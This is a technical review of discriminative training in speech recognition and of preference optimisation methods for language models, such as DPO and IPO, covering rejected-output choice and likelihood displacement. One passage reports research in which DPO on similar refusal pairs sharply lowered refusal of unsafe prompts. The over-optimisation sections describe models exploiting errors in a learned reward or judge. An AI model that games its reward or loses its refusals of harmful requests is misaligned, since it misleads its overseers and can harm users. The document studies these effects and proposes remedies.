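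Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compared training on sampled transcripts with training on N-best lists. Their starting point was an attention-based model trained to output letters on 12,500 hours of voice searches. Training on samples cut the expected number of word errors on held-out speech by about half, and more samples helped. But it raised the WER of the transcript that beam search returned. Training on N-best lists lowered that WER by about 10.4% relative to the starting model, and lists of four hypotheses worked about as well as longer ones.

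The two sampling results are compatible. Suppose the correct transcript has a probability of 0.10, a transcript with one error has 0.09, and the remaining 0.81 is spread over thousands of transcripts with four errors on average. The expected number of errors is 3.33. If training changes these probabilities to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, the expected number falls to 1.70, but the most probable transcript now contains an error. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues suggest a mismatch of this kind, because beam search concentrates on the most probable outputs while samples also include improbable ones.

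Their result does not rule out training on samples in general, since they note that Sak and colleagues did so successfully with another architecture, the recurrent neural aligner. The mismatch also depends on the decoder. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, drew several transcripts at random and output the one most similar to the rest. With the largest Whisper model, a widely used recogniser, four samples gave a WER of 3.1% on clean audiobooks, against 3.6% for the best beam search. A smaller model trained only on audiobooks did better with beam search. Jinnai did not retrain the models, so the effect of both training on samples and decoding from them remains open. That combination is the relevant one for language models, which usually sample their responses.

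### Transducers and the size of the gains

Three groups soon applied the method to transducers. *Minimum Bayes Risk Training of RNN-Transducer for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Weng, Yu and colleagues at Tencent, 2019) used lists of only two hypotheses because memory was limited, and treated each hypothesis as one particular sequence of tokens and blanks. *Efficient minimum word error rate training of RNN-Transducer* (Guo, Tiwari and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) instead summed over all placements of the blanks, so that a transcript's score did not depend on which placements beam search had found. *On Minimum Word Error Rate Training of the Hybrid Autoregressive Transducer* (Lu, Meng and colleagues at Microsoft, 2020) did the same for a variant that predicts blanks separately from tokens.

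| Experiment | Hypotheses | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhavalkar and colleagues, one-directional encoder | 4 | 8.1% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Prabhavalkar and colleagues, two-directional encoder | 4 | 7.2% | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Weng and colleagues, read Mandarin (characters) | 2 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Weng and colleagues, spontaneous Mandarin (characters) | 2 | 15.4% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
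| Guo, Tiwari and colleagues, voice commands | 4 | not reported | not reported | 3.6% |
| Lu and colleagues, mixed English speech | 4 | 16.3% | 15.9% | 2.5% |

The Mandarin test sets contain only 1.5 and 2 hours of speech, so the results in those two rows are the least certain. With the gain in the first row, the attention-based model matched Google's conventional recogniser, which had already undergone sMBR training.

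MWER training helped more where likelihood training had left a systematic fault. Transducers tend to score short transcripts too highly, and engineers often compensate by dividing the log probability by the length. In Lu and colleagues' experiments without that correction, MWER training lowered WER from 17.2% to 16.5%, a relative reduction of 4.1%. Guo, Tiwari and colleagues added an end-of-sentence token to their model, which made it stop too early and drop words. MWER training then reduced errors by 9.2%.

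*Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) notes that MWER helps these models less than it helped conventional ones, and suggests that this is because likelihood training has already optimised them on whole sequences. The equivalence with MMI supports this explanation. Training for conventional recognisers switched from frame labels to whole sequences and from judging sentences right or wrong to counting errors, often in one step. For end-to-end models, only the second change remains. In Veselý and colleagues' experiments, sMBR made only about 2% fewer errors than MMI, so the gains in the table are not small by comparison.

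Part of the gain may instead come from training the decoder to continue from its own tokens, including wrong ones, as it does in use. MWER training does this, but during likelihood training Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues always gave the decoder the correct previous tokens.

### Starting points, likelihood terms and stale lists

MWER training has to start from a model that already works. From a random start, beam search would return four nonsensical transcripts, and the differences in their error counts would carry little information. All these groups therefore began with likelihood training and then made small changes to the model. Guo, Tiwari and colleagues lowered the main learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, and Lu and colleagues used a constant $10^{-6}$. After five passes of likelihood training, Weng and colleagues' second stage converged within one pass over the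 data.

The habit of mixing in the likelihood also survived. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{MWER}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{CE}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the correct transcript, and compare the mixture with F-smoothing. They found a positive $\lambda$ important for stable training and used 0.01. In the four-transcript example, this adds only 0.01 to the correct transcript's push of 0.255. But it acts when the MWER gradient cannot. Their list contains only what beam search finds, so the correct transcript may be missing, and if every entry has the same number of errors, the MWER gradient is zero. The extra term also opposes a general loss of probability to transcripts outside the list, at least for the correct one.

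Weng and colleagues included the likelihood loss, with an untuned weight of 1.0, because beam search slowed down considerably without it. They do not give a cause, but the slowdown would fit a model whose probability was spreading over many partial transcripts. Neither Guo, Tiwari and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues include a likelihood term in their published losses, yet both groups lowered the WER. A short run with a small learning rate may provide enough protection without one.

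Stored competitors go out of date faster than they did with lattices. Guo, Tiwari and colleagues tried to save time by decoding a block of data in advance, training on the stored lists, and then decoding the next block with the updated model. During training, they always used the current model's probabilities for the stored transcripts. With blocks of 1.25 million utterances, a twentieth of the data, the WER was almost the same as with new lists for every batch, and training was six times as fast. With blocks of 2.5 million, the loss stopped falling. Woodland and Povey could reuse their lattices throughout training. After training has made the first few competitors unlikely, a lattice still contains thousands of others, while a list of four has almost none.

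## Language-model experiments on the choice of rejected outputs

The speech experiments did not settle whether a model learns most from its own mistakes. Su and colleagues' recogniser improved more with its own lattices than with an older model's, but the older model was also worse, so the quality of the competing transcriptions could explain the result. Language-model researchers can separate the two explanations more easily because any model can supply the outputs in a preference pair. In their early experiments, training on a model's own outputs worked better. In later ones, this advantage depended on how good the model already was, and the chosen output often mattered more than the rejected one.

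### The 2024 case for a model's own outputs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared two sources of preference pairs for training with IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the chosen output's relative lead towards a fixed target. The offline runs used pairs from an existing dataset. In the online runs, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt and a preference model picked the better one. This preference model was trained on the same dataset, so the online runs had no extra information about what people prefer. The language models had 770 million parameters, and a separate preference model with 11 billion stood in for human judges.

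Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

Training offline on a better model's outputs did not close the gap with online training. Tang and colleagues took the final model from an online run, a model that won most of its comparisons, and used it to generate both outputs in each pair of a new offline dataset. A fresh copy of the starting model improved only slightly when trained on these pairs. Pairing the final model's outputs with those of an earlier checkpoint, from step 800, worked no better, although the two outputs in each pair differed more in quality. Offline training worked best when at least one output came from the starting model or something close to it. Unlike in the speech experiments, the better model's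 outputs made less useful pairs, so quality cannot explain the result.

How recently the model had generated the pairs also mattered. When Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and shuffled them, offline training on the shuffled pairs was little better than training on the original dataset, except for general chat. Light shuffling did no harm, much as end-to-end speech recognisers could be trained on moderately old lists of competitors. When the loss only raised the probability of the winning response, the fully shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. This suggests that old pairs do harm mainly through their rejected responses.

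Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when fresh samples from the current model help. They built artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on response length. Sampling more often led to faster learning and better results when the best length was far from what the starting model usually wrote, but made almost no difference when that length was already typical. Fresh samples also helped when a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with reinforcement learning on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions.

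Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO on the current model's outputs beat DPO on a fixed dataset in the length tasks that required a large change in the model's outputs. They made this direct comparison only in artificial settings, so it is weaker evidence than Tang and colleagues' experiments about how the methods compare on realistic preferences.

### When another source works better

The advantage of a model's own outputs does not hold for every model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback or from the model at the start of that round. Both sources used the same prompts, and the preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

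| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Dataset | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Dataset | Dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Dataset | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | Dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama-3, which had already been through extensive instruction training, gained about three times as much from its own pairs as from the dataset's. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, gained more than twice as much from the dataset pairs as from its own. After one round of training on the dataset pairs, Zephyr gained more from its own pairs, 12.5 points compared with 3.0 from the dataset's. Phi-2 and two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, did slightly better with the dataset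 pairs in every comparison, but their win rates were all below 10%, so the differences are small.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs diverse examples and only later benefits from refining its own best responses. MWER training also has to start from a model that already works. Sun and colleagues also propose a simple check that compares the model's responses with the dataset's and selects whichever the preference model ranks higher for training. PairRM ranked Llama-3's own responses higher in 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's in 40% and Phi-2's in 23%, which correctly predicts the better source in the first round. The check failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. PairRM then ranked Zephyr's responses higher in 58% of comparisons, but the dataset still produced the larger gain.

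One further run comes close to a test missing from the speech studies, a comparison of two models that are similar in quality but make different mistakes. After its round on the dataset, Zephyr had a win rate of 20.8%, not far below the original Llama-3's 24.6%. Training on pairs from Llama-3 then raised Zephyr's win rate to 29.3%, while training on its own pairs raised it to 33.3%. Zephyr's own outputs were therefore more useful, even though they were probably slightly worse. However, the two sets of pairs differed in their chosen outputs as well as their rejected ones, so this result does not show that Zephyr's own mistakes made the difference.

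### Changing only the rejected output

In speech recognition, the correct transcript stays the same when researchers change the lattice. The nearest equivalent for language models is an experiment in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025). They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and collected five responses to each prompt. A reward model ranked the responses from best to worst. The next table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates, averaged over three runs, when the chosen output was always the best of the five. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%.

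| Rejected output | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning on the chosen outputs) | 18.7% | 35.8% |
| Second best | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Third | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Fourth | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Sample from the current model | 19.0% | 37.6% |

Training without a rejected output produced most of the improvement. Adding one changed the win rate by between −2.2 and +2.2 points. Rejecting samples from the current model worked better than rejecting the worst stored response on one dataset and worse on the other. The quality of the chosen output mattered much more. On UltraFeedback, with the worst response always rejected, choosing the best response instead of the fourth-best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

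Pan and colleagues also explain why random samples from the current model add so little. At the start of training, DPO pushes every rejected output down with the same weight, $\beta/2$. If the rejected outputs are ordinary samples from the model, the average direction of that push is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The pushes cancel, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs. Pan and colleagues show that, for small $\beta$, the main correction is a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

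A random sample is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because the model produces both good and bad outputs. Lowering all their probabilities in proportion to their size has no net effect, so training has to single out the bad outputs. Online methods do this with a preference model, and MPE does it by subtracting the average accuracy.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues fits this account. They sampled responses from the model, chose rejected outputs from these by rejection sampling, and mixed them into the stored data. When the chosen outputs had the same average quality, a 10% share of these rejected outputs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. This gain of about 5 points exceeds the whole spread between the second-best and worst stored responses, so a rejected output's source may matter more than its quality score. But accuracy on TruthfulQA,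 a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%, and the win rate rose by only about 2 points when the chosen outputs were poor.

### Near misses and clear failures

MMI gives most weight to the highest-scoring competitors, which are often near misses, while boosted MMI shifts some weight towards competitors with more errors. In preference training, clearly worse rejected outputs have a small advantage. Pan and colleagues kept the chosen outputs the same and widened the average reward gap from 1.9 to 3.5, which raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another set of pairs, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%.

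One possible reason is that the reward model may easily rank the worse of two nearly equal answers higher, so labels for such pairs are less reliable. In speech recognition, a transcript with one wrong word is definitely worse than the correct transcript, so label reliability does not justify boosting the clear failures there.

The worst output is not necessarily the best one to reject, however. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report in *CroCo* that Xiao and colleagues got the best results when the rejected output's reward was about two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards followed a normal distribution, only one or two of 64 samples would score lower. The rule would then differ little from taking the worst sample,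 except that it would avoid extreme failures such as broken or empty text.

Zhang and colleagues applied the rule in seven languages with two models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. For each of 20,000 prompts per language, each model wrote 64 responses, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. After DPO on the resulting pairs, EuroLLM won 54% to 58% of comparisons with its original version, depending on the language, and aya-3B won 56% to 66%. A second judge gave smaller margins and preferred the original aya-3B in Danish and English. Using responses from another model reduced the benefit.

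On tests of knowledge and comprehension, joint training across languages on only the highest-scoring responses lowered aya-3B's scores by 4.5 to 10.5 points per language, whereas DPO, which also trains on rejected outputs, changed them by at most 0.6. The supervised runs used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 40 times that of the DPO runs. Large updates could account for much of the drop, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rejected outputs.

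### One competitor or several

List-wise losses compare several outputs at once. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, RRHF, which ranks a list of responses by reward and penalises every pair that the model puts in the wrong order. RRHF also trains directly on the top response. In principle, list-wise losses use more of the available competitors, as a lattice does, but there is little controlled evidence that the extra competitors help.

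The most relevant experiment tests Discriminative Fine-Tuning (DFT), Guo and colleagues' method, which treats the dataset's answer as correct and draws competitors from the base model. They trained Mistral-7B on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, discarded the rejected ones, and measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. DFT2 is the version that needs less computation, and SPIN uses the DPO loss with the base model's samples as rejected outputs.

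| Training | 1 competitor | 2 competitors | 4 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 62.3% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| DFT2 | 62.4% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| SimPO with a likelihood term | 60.1% | 60.1% | 59.6% |
| SPIN | 57.4% | 57.8% | 57.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 61.8%. Using two competitors per step instead of one helped a little, and using four was slightly worse than using two. Guo and colleagues suspect that using four led to overfitting. On AlpacaEval 2, the second competitor helped much more, but increasing the number to four again did not help.

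Guo and colleagues attribute DFT's lead over the pairwise methods partly to its list-wise loss, which concentrates on the strongest competitors. The table gives little support for that explanation. DFT2's lead over SimPO with a likelihood term was already 2.4 points with one competitor per step, and it was the same with two and 2.7 points with four. The comparison with SPIN is also unfavourable to pairwise training because SPIN started from a pretrained model with no instruction training. Most of SPIN's deficit comes from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow precise instructions such as length limits. SPIN scored 23% on it, compared with 50% for supervised fine-tuning.

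DFT did about as well without any preference labels as a conventional pipeline of supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's chosen responses followed by DPO on its pairs, which averaged 63.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, DFT trailed DPO and SimPO. In maths, a model trained with DFT on 395,000 worked problems solved 79.2% of the school problems in GSM8K, compared with 77.7% for a model with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. On the harder MATH benchmark the two were almost level, at 28.3% and 28.2%.

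The best temperature $\tau$ for DFT was 1.0 in both experiments, and at that value the exact loss is identical to supervised fine-tuning because its denominator always equals one. Any benefit must therefore come from the way DFT estimates the denominator, or from differences in tuning. The estimate uses only a few samples, which cover a small part of the possible outputs. Training can lower the estimate by moving probability away from the kinds of output that appear in the samples, even though the true denominator stays at one.

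### Weaker samplers and higher temperatures

This makes the choice of sampler important, and DFT's sampler partly resembles the weak language models used in speech training. A unigram model made plausible-sounding mistakes more prominent in the denominator than they would be in the finished recogniser. Similarly, Guo and colleagues instruct the model to be an unhelpful assistant, which brings out bad answers it would otherwise seldom give. Average accuracy was 62.8% with this instruction and 62.4% with one asking for truthful answers. The difference is small but in the direction expected from the speech recipe.

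A higher sampling temperature is closer to scaling down the acoustic scores, since both flatten a distribution over outputs. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. Rejected outputs sampled this way would contain more of the model's potential mistakes. The pushes would also no longer cancel, because the sampler would produce those mistakes more often than the model does.

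Over 100 such choices, a sample would contain about 25 wrong tokens instead of 10, and each wrong token makes the text after it stranger. Scaling down the scores helped speech recognisers when a pruned lattice had already removed the nonsense. A language model's outputs are not pruned this way, so a reward model or a limit on the eligible tokens would have to remove the nonsense instead.

None of the experiments described here varies only the temperature at which the rejected outputs are sampled. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 throughout and allowed only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of temperature.

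### New pairs each round

In iterated DPO, the model generates new pairs after each round of training. Sun and colleagues gained much more from this than speech researchers did from regenerating lattices, which gave Woodland and Povey no improvement and Veselý and colleagues only a little. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points in the first round from pairs it generated itself and another 10.5 in the second from new ones. After a first round on the dataset, a second round on the dataset added only 0.1 points, while a second round on newly generated pairs added 12.8.

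Part of the difference is that each round's new lattice contains new competitors for the same correct transcript, while a new preference pair also contains a new chosen output, usually a better one because the model has improved. The chosen output mattered a lot in Pan and colleagues' experiments, so better chosen outputs could account for much of the gain.

Two rounds are also too few to show when further training stops helping. Llama-3's responses were 29% longer after the second round than before training, and the win rate's correction for length may not fully remove the advantage of longer responses. In Tang and colleagues' longer runs, win rates rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. Their preference model became less accurate on the new outputs because these grew less similar to the pairs it had learned from. In speech recognition, the accuracy of a human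 transcript does not depend on how much the recogniser changes.

Regenerating pairs during training does not always help, either. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked no better than generating them once beforehand. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes an agent for long research tasks, also uses a single round, to avoid repeated interaction. It pairs the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs.

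Coverage explains the rest of the difference. A lattice can hold billions of transcripts, so it probably already contains any competitor that becomes a problem later in training, while a preference pair holds only one competitor. If a certain mistake occurs in 1% of a model's responses, two samples will include it about 2% of the time and 64 samples about 47% of the time. Once training has corrected the mistakes in the current pairs, only new samples can reveal the others.

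Even 64 samples are a poor substitute for a lattice, because they seldom differ from one another by only a few words. In a lattice, the words that transcripts share cancel in the gradient, so training lowers the probability of the error itself. Two essays on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common, so even when the rejected one is worse because of a single false claim, DPO lowers the probability of all its wording.

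## Language-model experiments on overfitting and falling likelihoods

The chosen and rejected outputs in a preference pair usually share vocabulary, style and facts, so when DPO lowers the probability of the rejected output, it can lower the chosen output's probability too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls during training, but the chosen outputs end up less probable, on average, than they were at the start, and the probability lost by the pair moves to other outputs.

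### A model with three outputs

Even a model with a single parameter $\theta$ can produce the effect. Suppose it has only three possible outputs, with scores of $-\theta$ for the chosen one, $-2\theta$ for the rejected one and 0 for a third that appears in no pair. Each output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three have a probability of 0.33, and the reference model is a copy of the initial model.

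The chosen output's lead over the rejected one is $-\theta - (-2\theta) = \theta$, so the DPO loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\theta})$, which keeps falling as $\theta$ grows. At $\theta = 2$, the chosen output's probability is

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{1 + e^{-2} + e^{-4}} = 0.12.$$

The chosen output is now seven times as probable as the rejected one, which has fallen to 0.02. But the third output has the remaining 0.87.

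An MMI loss with all three outputs in the denominator is $\theta + \log(1 + e^{-\theta} + e^{-2\theta})$, the negative log probability of the chosen output. Its minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where the model starts, so training doesn't change the model. No value of $\theta$ can raise the chosen output's probability above 0.33, but the full denominator at least keeps training from lowering it. Without the third output, the denominator would contain only the chosen and rejected outputs, and MMI would fail in the same way as DPO, much as recognisers drifted towards silence when their lattices omitted silence.

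The failure also depends on the shared parameter. If each output had its own score, DPO would raise the chosen score and lower the rejected one by the same amount, so the chosen output's probability would always rise.

### Similar pairs and opposite meanings

Razin and colleagues produced the effect in real models with an almost equally simple setup. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it in a single token. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, while versions of "Yes" gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained.

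When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03. But the outputs that gained probability were variants such as "yes", so the answer kept its meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

They explain this geometrically. A language model scores a token by taking the dot product of a hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and both vectors point towards negation but the one for "Never" points further. The difference then points away from negation, so "Yes" becomes more likely. The three-output model is the one-dimensional case, with token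 vectors of −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 0 for "Yes".

For whole responses, the same analysis suggests a measure of similarity that Razin and colleagues call the CHES score,

$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the chosen and the rejected response. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The higher the scores, the more the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring sets the chosen responses gained. Edit distance, which earlier researchers had proposed as the cause, did not predict the losses. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so the raw score partly measures length.

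Razin and colleagues showed that this can make a model less safe. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refused most of them, and labelled refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop.

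Discriminative training in speech recognition routinely uses near misses, which are incorrect transcripts close to the correct one. They do not cause the same damage there because a lattice puts thousands of them in one denominator, so lowering the probability of one cannot raise another's without the objective accounting for it. When a preference pair consists of two similar refusals, the loss has no term for the response that complies, so that response's probability can rise unchecked.

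### Pushing down an improbable output

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for the outputs that gain probability when Pythia and Qwen1.5 models are trained on fixed preference data. They tracked the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both, and all of these became less probable. They then took the model's most probable next token at every position of the chosen response. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data.

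The cause is the way a network turns scores into probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size 1 pushes down the log probability of the third. The step raises the scores of the first two tokens by their own probabilities, 0.90 and 0.09, and lowers the third token's score by 0.99. The new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses about half its probability even though the step targeted only the third. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

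Pushing down the most probable token with the same step has a much milder effect, giving probabilities of 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. This may explain why a model's own outputs often work better as rejected outputs than those from a fixed dataset, since the model already assigns them fairly high probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 study of models that handle images and text, also traces the squeezing to rejected outputs that are too easy. DPO's weight shrinks on such pairs, but often not enough to suppress a large, noisy gradient.

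When the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the upward push on one and the downward push on the other cancel for every other token. Once two responses diverge, their tokens follow different preceding text, so the pushes act on different predictions and no longer cancel in this way. In a hybrid recogniser, competing transcripts all label the same frames of audio, so the pushes continue to cancel until the end of the sentence.

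Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected response is no longer improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than a conventionally fine-tuned one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO on both models, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%.

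### When a lower likelihood does no harm

Razin and colleagues suggest that likelihood displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, since many developers have used DPO successfully. Lambert writes that the practical impact of displacement is not well known.

One theoretical argument makes the fall look unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it: the average change in log probability, relative to the reference model, equals a negative KL divergence, so DPO must lower the chosen outputs' likelihood. The identity holds for outputs drawn from the reference model,

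$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0,$$

but the average includes the rejected outputs as well as the chosen ones. If training moves two equally probable outputs to 0.8 and 0.2, their log probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92. The average falls while the chosen output gains.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found a reason why a real fall in a response's likelihood may matter little. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. The model may only have stopped using one odd word from the dataset, and the responses it generates need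 not get worse, because they use its own wording.

Translation is a test case close to speech recognition because the better output is known. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) used machine translations as rejected outputs and professional corrections of them as chosen ones. They trained with IPO, the DPO variant with a fixed target lead. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality.

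| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 93.3 |
| IPO | 96.9 | 72.6 |
| IPO with a likelihood term | 97.2 | 93.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO | 97.3 | 93.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then IPO with a likelihood term | 97.4 | 94.1 |

IPO alone lowered the likelihood of both the preferred and rejected translations in both languages. This did no harm in German, because the model could already translate well. In Russian, the model often translated its instructions instead of the text before this training, and IPO did not correct this because it only separated the likelihoods of two improbable outputs. The speech recognition practice of starting discriminative training from a good likelihood-trained model applies here almost unchanged.

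Raising the likelihood of chosen outputs does not guarantee a better model. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the best models were not those that gave chosen outputs the highest likelihood or the largest margin over rejected ones. Falling likelihoods are riskiest on tasks with few acceptable outputs, such as maths and reasoning, because most of the outputs that could gain probability are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on these tasks.

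### Training past the best point

Over-optimisation, in which training keeps improving its objective while the quality people care about declines, is a broader failure than displacement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates a pattern Gao and colleagues found in 2023 for models trained against a learned reward. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, true quality first grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, then peaks and falls. A curve such as $\sqrt{K} - 0.1K$ has this shape, peaking at $K = 25$ and returning to zero at $K = 100$.

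*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which don't use a separate reward model. This occurred in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and at different KL budgets. Displacement, a fall in the likelihood of chosen outputs, can also begin late in training. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen outputs' log probability relative to the reference model rose briefly under DPO, then dropped markedly after step 1,000.

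The curves resemble those for MMI, whose test error was usually lowest after two passes, but the causes overlap only partly. In speech recognition, success is measured against transcripts that are nearly always right, so the problem is fitting to too little data or too few competitors. In preference optimization, quality is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, and a model can exploit errors in the estimate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the best KL budget must therefore depend on the number of comparisons. I-smoothing already adjusted to the amount of data, since its fixed number of imaginary frames counted for less as real data grew.

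Early stopping carries over directly if there is a trustworthy measure of when to stop. Berger and colleagues scored new translations after every pass and stopped when the score had not improved for three passes. In Russian, the fine-tuned model reached its stopping point after 2 passes of IPO, or 10 when the loss included a likelihood term. In speech, the H-criterion likewise made the stopping time less critical. For open-ended writing, the score would have to come from a judge model, which is easier to exploit than a word error rate.

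A larger $\beta$ also limits training by weakening DPO's push sooner as the chosen output's relative lead grows. At a lead of 2, the push still has 90% of its initial strength with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 24% with $\beta = 1$. IPO sets an explicit limit, a target lead of $1/(2\beta)$. In the three-output model, IPO with $\beta = 0.25$ would take $\theta$ to 2 and the chosen output's probability to 0.12, while $\beta = 1$ would stop $\theta$ at 0.5 and leave that probability at 0.31.

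$\beta$ has the same position in the formula as the acoustic scale $\kappa$ in speech recognition, but the match is loose. Raising $\kappa$ made MMI worse for Woodland and Povey because fewer competitors then affected training. That cannot happen in a preference pair, which has only one competitor. $\beta$ limits how far the model moves, so it has more in common with the smoothing constant $\tau$.

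### Likelihood terms and limits on the rejected output

The most common repair adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen output:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

Adding a likelihood term to the loss is an older idea than DPO. Liu and colleagues list such a term in SLiC-HF's loss, and speech researchers had used the H-criterion and F-smoothing long before. In the three-output model with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the term limits the displacement but does not fully prevent it. Training stops near $\theta = 0.57$, where the chosen output's probability is 0.30, down from 0.33.

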